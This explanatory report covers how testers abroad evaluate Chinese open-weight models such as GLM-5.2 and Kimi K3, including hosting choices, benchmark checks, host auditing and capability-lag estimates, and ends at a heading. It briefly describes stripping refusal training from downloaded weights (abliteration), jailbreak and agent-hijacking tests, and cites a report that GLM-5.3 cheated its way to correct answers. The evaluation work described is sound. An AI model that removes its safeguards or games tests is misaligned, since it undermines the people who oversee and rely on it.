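# Independent evaluation of foreign-developed open-weight AI models

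## What outside testers can and cannot do with published weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies. Government institutes, security firms, rival developers and academics in other countries have been testing them since 2025 without the companies' cooperation. Businesses read the results when deciding whether to install such a model. Governments read them to gauge how close China is to the United States in AI and what a hacker could do with a model that is free to download.

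A language model's parameters, or weights, are billions or trillions of numbers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) compares them to dials that an algorithm turns during training until the model can predict text, and much of what the model has learned ends up in their settings. American developers generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Outsiders can use these closed models only through an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls, so the developer can log every question, change the model overnight or close a tester's account. A developer has no such control over weights that someone else has already downloaded.

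Testers abroad can start work as soon as a model's weights are published, because the licence already gives them permission. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. TechInformed reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing rival, wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which also lets third parties run the model on their own machines. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three outside organisations tested it without needing the company's agreement. Two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, had results by 25 June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment on 8 July.

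Outside testers still get only part of what the developer has. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that open weight "is not the same as" open source, because a company can publish the weights and keep the training data and development history to itself. The missing data matters most when a test uses public material. Japan's AI Safety Institute had GLM-5.3 attack known flaws in a browser component and could not tell whether the model had worked out its attacks or had been trained on published ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Landay also worries that a model might "phone home" with users' data, but that risk is easier to handle. Weights cannot open a connection by themselves, though the software around them can, and a tester can run both on a machine with no internet access.

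### Running a downloaded model

GLM-5.2 is too large to fit on a laptop. It has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Quantization, or storing the weights at lower numerical precision, reduces that to about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits, at some risk to quality. Even then, it takes six of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips just to hold the model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is nearly four times as large.

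Testers with enough hardware, owned or rented, can self-host, which means running the downloaded weights on computers they control. Others use a third-party host, a company that didn't develop the model but runs it and sells access to it. In *GLM 5.2*, the hobbyist tester okuvshynov describes using a third-party host after finding the model "way too slow to run locally".

The same weights can perform differently depending on the serving configuration, which is everything besides the weights that affects the output: numerical precision, prompt format, sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the choice of each word), software and hardware. For example, a shop chooses a serving configuration when it uses the 8-bit version of a model for its website's chatbot to save money and instructs it to keep its answers short. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), mathematics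 scores fell by 5–10% when the testers left out an answer format that Z.ai recommends.

A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs an agent scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps. In a coding assistant, for example, the model proposes a change, the scaffold edits the file, runs the program and passes back the error message, and the model tries again. The scaffold also sets limits, such as the 300 messages per task that CAISI's scaffold allowed when it tested whether models could write working attack code. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, settings and scaffold to get a model's best performance, and a low score can reflect poor elicitation as easily as a weak model.

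Developers can protect a model against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. For example, a chatbot declines to write an email that tricks pensioners out of their bank details because its developer trained it to refuse. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, such as a filter that scans each request and blocks harmful ones before the model answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the filters or account bans, which remain on the developer's servers. However, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

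A self-hosted test is weak evidence of how the developer's own app behaves. CAISI did not use Z.ai's API to test GLM-5.2, and it warned that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### With and without the developer's help

A developer that cooperates can let testers in before release. CAISI and its British counterpart ran joint pre-release tests when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to a list of its work at NIST, the US standards agency. The developer can also give testers a version that the public never gets. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three American models had their system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Engineers who built a model also know which settings suit it and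 can often see why a run has failed. They can read the draft findings and object to them before publication.

An outside tester, one who works without the developer's cooperation, gets the weights and none of this.

These losses vary in severity. The clearest is the loss of early access, as Kimi K3 showed. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Without waiting for the weights, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of how the model was available then, they could run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

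The lack of a safeguards-off version matters less when the weights are published. A self-hosted model has no system-level safeguards unless the tester adds them, and the tester can also try to remove the model's refusals by altering its weights, a method known as abliteration. With a closed model, only the developer can make that change. CAISI chose not to abliterate GLM-5.2 and therefore treats its misuse results as a lower bound.

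The developer's technical help is harder to replace. Outside testers have the developer's public documentation, its published scores and their own logs. Japan's institute needed all of its logs to discover that GLM-5.3 had mostly failed to submit its work for scoring, a fault that disappeared when the institute changed its own settings. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested in July 2026, and it thinks its set-up probably underestimates them slightly. When developers help test the American models but not the Chinese ones, part of the measured gap may be due to that help.

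CAISI's GLM-5.2 report lists Z.ai's published claims beside CAISI's own results on each subject, which partly substitutes for a reply from Z.ai to the findings. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported nothing on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Published weights also give outside testers some advantages. Testers usually sign no access agreement, so the developer cannot delay a report or ask for cuts. By running the model themselves, they can keep their questions secret, which is impossible when they send them to the developer's API. For example, CAISI has a private test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and self-hosting prevented Z.ai from seeing it. A downloaded copy also never changes, so another team can repeat a test on the same model years later. Some research requires the weights themselves, including part of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency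 team.

Chinese developers also cooperate with testers, on terms they choose. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking skills and let vetted security partners examine it during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The testers and their tests

CAISI is part of NIST and has a government mandate to evaluate Chinese models. NIST has since renamed it CAISSI, but the tests discussed here appeared under the older name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of advanced models since 2023. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and its recent tests of open-weight models concern attack code. Irregular is a security firm that builds its own simulated attacks. *Open-weight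 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its work on GLM-5.3. Anthropic, which published its own test of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it may have an interest in the results.

Academics are by far the largest group of outside testers. They compare open-weight models in thousands of papers a year and build tests that the institutes then use. For example, CAISI, UK AISI and the Japanese institute have all used ExploitBench, an attack-code benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

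The table lists the main evaluations by institutes and companies. "Public weights" means that anyone could already download the model when the results came out, and "self-hosted" marks tests in which the tester is known to have run the weights itself. Testers do not always run public weights themselves. In the latest entry, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute accessed the model through an API, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, although Moonshot had published the weights the month before.

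| Date | Model | Tester | Subject | Access route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | CAISI | General capabilities, hacking | Public weights | CAISI |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General capabilities | Public weights | NIST |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Semgrep; Graphistry | Security tasks | Public weights | Axios |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General capabilities, hacking, agent hijacking, safeguards | Public weights, self-hosted | CAISI |
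| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Hacking tasks, simulated networks | Public weights, not through the developers' services | AISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Irregular | Hacking tasks, search for new flaws | Public weights, self-hosted | Irregular |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Attack code, simulated network | Hosted model, weights not yet public | UK AISI and CAISI |
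| 17 Sept 2026 | GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | Public weights | Fasano and colleagues |
| 29 Sept 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Attack code, safeguards | Public weights | Fasano and colleagues |
| 2 Oct 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Attack code | Public weights | 日本時事新聞 |
| Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Multi-stage attacks, obedience to instructions | Public weights, official release | Pogorelec |
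| 30 Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Attack code | Public weights | 日本時事新聞 |
| 8 Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated networks | API | AISI |

Every model in the table is Chinese. OpenAI and Google publish some weights but keep their most capable systems closed. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips because of US export controls, so they gain from publishing their best models for other firms to run on their own computers. Scientists who use open-weight models also mostly choose Chinese ones. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the language models that researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up about three fifths of that open-weight use. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers, compared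 with 8.6% for Meta's Llama and 0.7% for OpenAI's open-weight family.

Much of this demand comes from China. Dunivin estimates that, with other factors held constant, 37% of single-family papers with at least one Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The testers can't be choosing models by popularity, since Qwen has no row in the table.

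## How testers obtain the model and check that it runs correctly

Testers can download and self-host an open-weight model, pay the developer for API access, or pay a third-party host. The published result carries the same model name in each case. But a self-hosted test measures the weights in a set-up the tester chose, while a test through an API measures a company's service, including anything the company has added or changed.

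### Self-hosting

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is the best-documented example. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers that it controlled. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5*, offers the model in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. CAISI wanted to test the version that Z.ai's own users get. It chose the 8-bit one because a listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, suggested that Z.ai served that version.

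CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings. These were the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each question), the maximum length of its input and output, how much reasoning it did before answering, and two sampling settings, temperature and top-p. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, and top-p excludes the least likely words. CAISI had set up DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way in April 2026, using rented H200 and B200 chips and the developer's settings.

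A single setting can change a model's scores a lot. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, the model scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks. On each benchmark, fewer than four points separated the best and worst of the five models CAISI compared, so without the prompt GLM-5.2 would have ranked last on all three instead of one. CAISI doesn't say whether the model reasoned worse without the prompt or just wrote its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

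A self-hosted set-up changes only when the tester changes it, but the tester can make mistakes that nobody else will notice. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a bad case with Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model. An engineer used vLLM, a free program for running downloaded models, to send 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2. Many of the requests should have led the model to call a tool, such as a search function, but it made only 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

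The main problem was the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. That text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn, but vLLM dropped the setting that adds it, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. Empty messages in the conversation history also turned into stray code, and vLLM discarded some valid calls because their labels lacked a prefix. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007. Anyone who had tested Kimi K2 as an agent on vLLM before the correction would have reported that it could barely use tools.

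The main expense is hardware. Spheron, a cloud company, says the 8-bit GLM-5.2 needs eight H200 chips in practice, which it rented out for $44.16 an hour at the end of October 2026. A 4-bit version would fit on four. Kimi K3 needs far more chips, although Moonshot already publishes it in a 4-bit format that takes up 1.56 terabytes. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running it on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour. A government institute can afford those rates, but it also pays for every hour its engineers spend looking for faults like the ones in vLLM.

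### The developer's own service

Testers who use the developer's API need no hardware of their own, and the developer's engineers have already made the model work. However, testers control only the prompt and the settings the developer allows. Moonshot, for example, fixes the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 when its Kimi models run in thinking mode. It did this after finding that users' settings had caused many of the odd benchmark scores they complained about, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

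The API can also run helpful steps that aren't part of the weights. Before Kimi K2 receives a conversation, Moonshot's service relabels earlier tool calls in the model's expected format. A component called the Enforcer then prevents the model from calling any tool the user hasn't offered. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Even after the template corrections, about a quarter of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM were invalid, compared with none on Moonshot's service.

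Some of these additions are hard to see from outside. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) profiled Alibaba's own service for its Qwen3.8-27B model and found that it applies a "presence penalty" of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words already in its answer. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them without that penalty will get noticeably different text.

Using the developer's API is often cheap. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that a full-length run of 100 million tokens (word fragments) on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's. For $46, a tester could rent eight H200 GPUs for about an hour.

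The loss of secrecy is a bigger drawback than the price. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, notes that a developer's API often has weaker data-security guarantees than third-party hosts do. Testers with private questions might therefore prefer not to use the developer's API, even though it is the obvious reference for how the model should behave.

A test through Z.ai's API is the most relevant one for a business considering buying access from Z.ai. It would also be closer to how CAISI tests American models, which it can reach only through cloud APIs. CAISI compares downloaded weights with finished services, so if OpenAI or Anthropic uses an aid like Moonshot's Enforcer, the aid helps only the American models. Nobody has measured whether this difference lowered GLM-5.2's scores.

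### Third-party hosts

Third-party hosts are as convenient as the developer's API, and the developer never sees the test questions. UK AISI accessed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through third-party hosts, which it did not name.

The host chooses the precision, software, chips and length limits, and can change any of them without telling customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 hosts listed on AI Ping, a Chinese monitoring service, in late 2025. Twenty-three of them sold access to DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts usually priced access close to the developer's own price, but they differed more in speed, how much text the model could take in and how they handled errors. The data cannot show whether the answers were equally good.

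Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, through many hosts and examined the answers. It concluded that the host was the biggest source of variation in the models' scores. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on these questions, but several hosts did not allow that many. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the reasoning effort setting never reached the model, so it scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

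Epoch counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, so part of the spread in scores comes from overloaded servers rather than damage to the model. It also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving a new model, GLM-4.6, than the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for government institutes, which try to publish within weeks of a release.

In the first days after a model's release, testers may have access only to a hosted version, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they ran a reduced set of tests on Kimi K3. Irregular later tested a self-hosted copy and could run all three of its test suites, including a search for unknown flaws in real software (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

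### Checking against the developer's scores

Testers can catch a faulty set-up by repeating a test for which the developer has published a score. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPQA-Diamond, and for GLM-5.2 with GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition. It measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 91.2% in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test is short. A score of 91.4% means about 181 right answers out of 198. Treating each question as an independent draw, the standard error is

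√(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 points, which is also the figure CAISI reports. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 87.5% to 95.3%. A fault that cost the model 3 points would take it from Z.ai's 91.2% to 88.2%, still inside that range.

A tester might flag a problem only when a single run scores below about 87.3%, which is two standard errors below the developer's 91.2%. The tester would then detect a 10-point loss about 98% of the time, a 3-point loss about a third of the time, and a 2-point loss about a fifth of the time.

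Averaging many runs of the test makes the check more precise. Because the tester and the developer use the same 198 questions, repetition removes much of the luck in individual answers. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when it changed nothing. Evaluators usually average between 8 and 32 runs.

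AIME is probably the better test for quantization. Moonshot uses an earlier edition in its own checks because long answers reveal memory faults and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. CAISI says it reproduced Z.ai's AIME 2026 score, listed as 99.2% on the model card, but it did not publish its own figure. It is also unclear from the card whether Z.ai measured its scores at 8 or 16 bits. If Z.ai used 8 bits, the match shows that CAISI ran that version properly, but not how much quality the model lost through compression.

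Neither test involves tools. Z.ai's card lists ten coding and agent benchmarks, but CAISI ran none of them, so it could not check its results on long tasks against the card. Two of the three faults that the vLLM engineer found appeared only in conversations that already contained tool calls, so a science quiz would not have revealed them.

On long tasks, the scaffold also affects the score. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. CAISI runs every model under similar conditions, so its rankings are more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

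### How much the same weights vary

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) provides the most tightly controlled measurement of how the serving program affects scores. The researchers ran five open-weight models in five popular serving programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and chip the same and set each program to always pick the most likely next word. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model that scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a program popular with hobbyists. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the best and worst program ranged from about 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model.

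The 16.6-point gap is an outlier. On the same mathematics problems, three of the five models each scored within 0.4 points across all the programs, and the other two scored lowest in Ollama. The GPQA gaps are harder to interpret. Slight differences in how programs round numbers can change one word early in an answer, which may change everything after it. With only 198 questions, that alone can shift a score by a few points without making the model any worse. Pape and colleagues found no program that was best overall.

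They also found that one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) varied by 8.9 points depending on which program served it. The models they tested had 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to GLM-5.2, which is at least 25 times larger.

Commercial hosts add further choices of their own. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts of Kimi K2 on a set of 4,000 requests. It counts how many of the model's tool calls follow the required format. It also measures whether the model calls tools on the same requests as on Moonshot's own API, using the F1 score:

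F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. The model's output is partly random, so even Moonshot's API matched itself only 84% of the time on average by this measure. Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. The table shows some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot tested on 15 November 2025.

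| Where the model ran | Tool calls made | Calls in valid format | Match with official API (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM, self-hosted | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.5% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

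Nebius's version called tools about half as often as Moonshot's. Baseten and Together scored poorly on format, but their figures are close to those from vLLM running the published weights. The most likely explanation is that these hosts served the right model without Moonshot's extra steps. For the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, 83% to 100% of calls were valid, depending on the host, and the model made 3,657 calls on Chutes compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's API.

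Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access and uses its own service as the standard, so it benefits when they score badly. However, it has published the test program and half of the requests, which lets a host challenge its result. Moonshot replaced this tool when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, after finding widespread gaps between official and third-party APIs. The new version has six checks, including long mathematics answers and image reading, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot also now lets hosts try models before release.

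*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B. Overall quality varied by only 4.8 points, but the 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit ones on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on AIME 2025. These figures are rough, since the paper gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. They still suggest that CAISI was right to check its 8-bit GLM-5.2 on a mathematics test as well as on GPQA-Diamond.

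### Checking which model a host serves

A host could also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect this. A quantized model can score almost as well as the original, especially if the host uses it for only some requests (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). A host that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on that setting.

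Statistical tests compare the wording of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers per prompt from a host and from a trusted copy of the same model, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Of the 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models that they tested in the summer of 2024, 11 failed. The failures don't prove fraud, since quantization or fine-tuning can also change a model's wording.

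*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the host's answer, and checks where the host's answer ranks. If the host runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. In the paper's experiments, the test detected a 4-bit version of Google's small Gemma 2 model more reliably than earlier methods.

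The difficulty is that honest hosts differ from one another too. Mei and colleagues designed their test around this problem. They run the claimed model locally and use it to measure how surprising each of the host's answers is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².

For each token, s is the surprise (minus the logarithm of the token's probability under the claimed model), H is the average surprise expected under that model, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. An answer from the claimed model should have a z near 0. A host's choice of temperature or penalties shifts z for all of its answers together, so the testers first find the temperature that brings the total closest to 0. Then they count the answers whose z is still above 3. They flag the host if the count is higher than it would be in 95% of audits with honest settings.

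An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one chip. In 2026, Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 ordinary hosted versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4, which they assumed were genuine. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to a different model. In 13 of 16 cases, the audit caught the swap at least 69% of the time.

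The test often misses substitutes that are closely related to the claimed model. When the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, the detection rate fell to 33% on short answers from one host and to almost zero on long answers from the developer's platform. The test is also unsuitable for detecting quantization, because Mei and colleagues count some 4-bit versions as honest. On short answers, 4-bit hosts almost always passed. The 2024 test treated any change in wording as a failure, so readers can't tell from the two sets of results whether hosts have become more honest.

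The test can raise false alarms if the list of honest settings is incomplete. When Mei and colleagues left penalties off the list, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own Qwen service in 27% of short-answer audits.

All three tests need a trusted copy of the model to compare with. That is easy for a model with 27 billion parameters, which fits on one chip, but Kimi K3 took 32 chips. A tester with a working copy of Kimi K3 could run the evaluation on it instead of checking another host. The tests would be more useful to an institute that rents enough hardware for a day to check a cheaper host, then runs its long and expensive agent evaluations on that host. In its account of its July 2026 tests, UK AISI mentions neither this kind of audit nor a comparison with the developers' scores, so readers have to trust its choice of host.

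## Capability benchmarks and the measured gap between countries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of school mathematics problems and 44% of a set of programming tasks. These percentages don't measure how far DeepSeek is behind OpenAI, so CAISI combines a model's results into a single score and converts that score into a capability lag. The lag is the time between the model's release and the earlier release of a leading model that performs equally well.

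### From many benchmarks to one score

CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who have sat papers of different difficulty. A student who gets half of a hard paper right can then come out ahead of one who gets most of an easy paper right. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, which has one formula:

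p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference θ − δ into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best reproduce the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so a task counts as difficult if few models solve it.

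The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The stronger of two models has better odds than the weaker one by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds, as in chess ratings:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times (10^1.15) V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), V4 Pro's odds are 9/14, or about 0.64 to 1, so it solves the task about 39% of the time. V4 Pro would solve 88% of tasks at a difficulty where GPT-5.5 solves 99%, and 7% where GPT-5.5 solves half.

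Scores on individual benchmarks suggest a much smaller gap than a factor of 14 in the odds. One of the widest gaps is on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of 4.5. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like the 99% example above and half were like the 50% one, GPT-5.5 would score 74.5% and V4 Pro 47%, an odds ratio of 3.3, even though the ratio on every task is 14.

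CAISI also has to decide how much each benchmark counts. Without weighting, a benchmark with 489 software problems would have 16 times the influence of one with 30 mathematics problems. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

Giving each model a single θ hides differences in its ability across subjects. A model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking gets a middling score, which understates its ability in mathematics and overstates it in hacking. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

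### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. V4 Pro came out in late April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, so CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged by about 8 months. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line has tended to run about 8 months ahead of the Chinese one.

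Chance affects that figure only slightly. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the best American score rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. An error of 28 points would therefore change the figure by about two weeks.

The rule for matching models can matter much more. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined score published by Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (released 20 April 2026) scored 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5 (150.0) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released 18 November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was more than 8 months behind if we match it to GPT-5, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, but 5 months behind if we count from the day an American model first passed its score. Both rules are defensible, but they give different gaps here because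 the best American score on this index barely moved between August and mid-November 2025.

These lags are all backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be much longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index when Moonshot announced the model in July 2026. The analyst also extended the Chinese trend line and estimated that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. The 11-month figure is a forecast and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which had no official score.

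### CAISI's results

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. There was almost no gap on general knowledge, where V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 90.2%. DeepSeek's models were improving quickly. R1 solved 25% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and V3.1, released seven months later, solved 55%, though CAISI did not say how many months DeepSeek lagged behind.

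The next evaluation, in December 2025, covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description is fair for software engineering, where it scored barely a point higher than V3.1 on SWE-bench, but seems harsh for the rest. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher on one of the two hacking benchmarks and about 7 points higher on each of the two mathematics benchmarks. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, a set of Stanford competition problems, it scored 93.1% and beat GPT-5.

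CAISI first published a figure for the lag in its May 2026 report on V4 Pro. In its July report, it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. The table combines the scores from both reports, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39 |
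| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | Not run |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

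CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag fell from 8 months in May to 6 in July, but this does not show that the lag itself shrank. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI used for both. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it matched to V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, which explains some of the difference. Part of the apparent gain may also come from changes to CAISI's tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, the attack-code benchmark.

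### What the models cost to use

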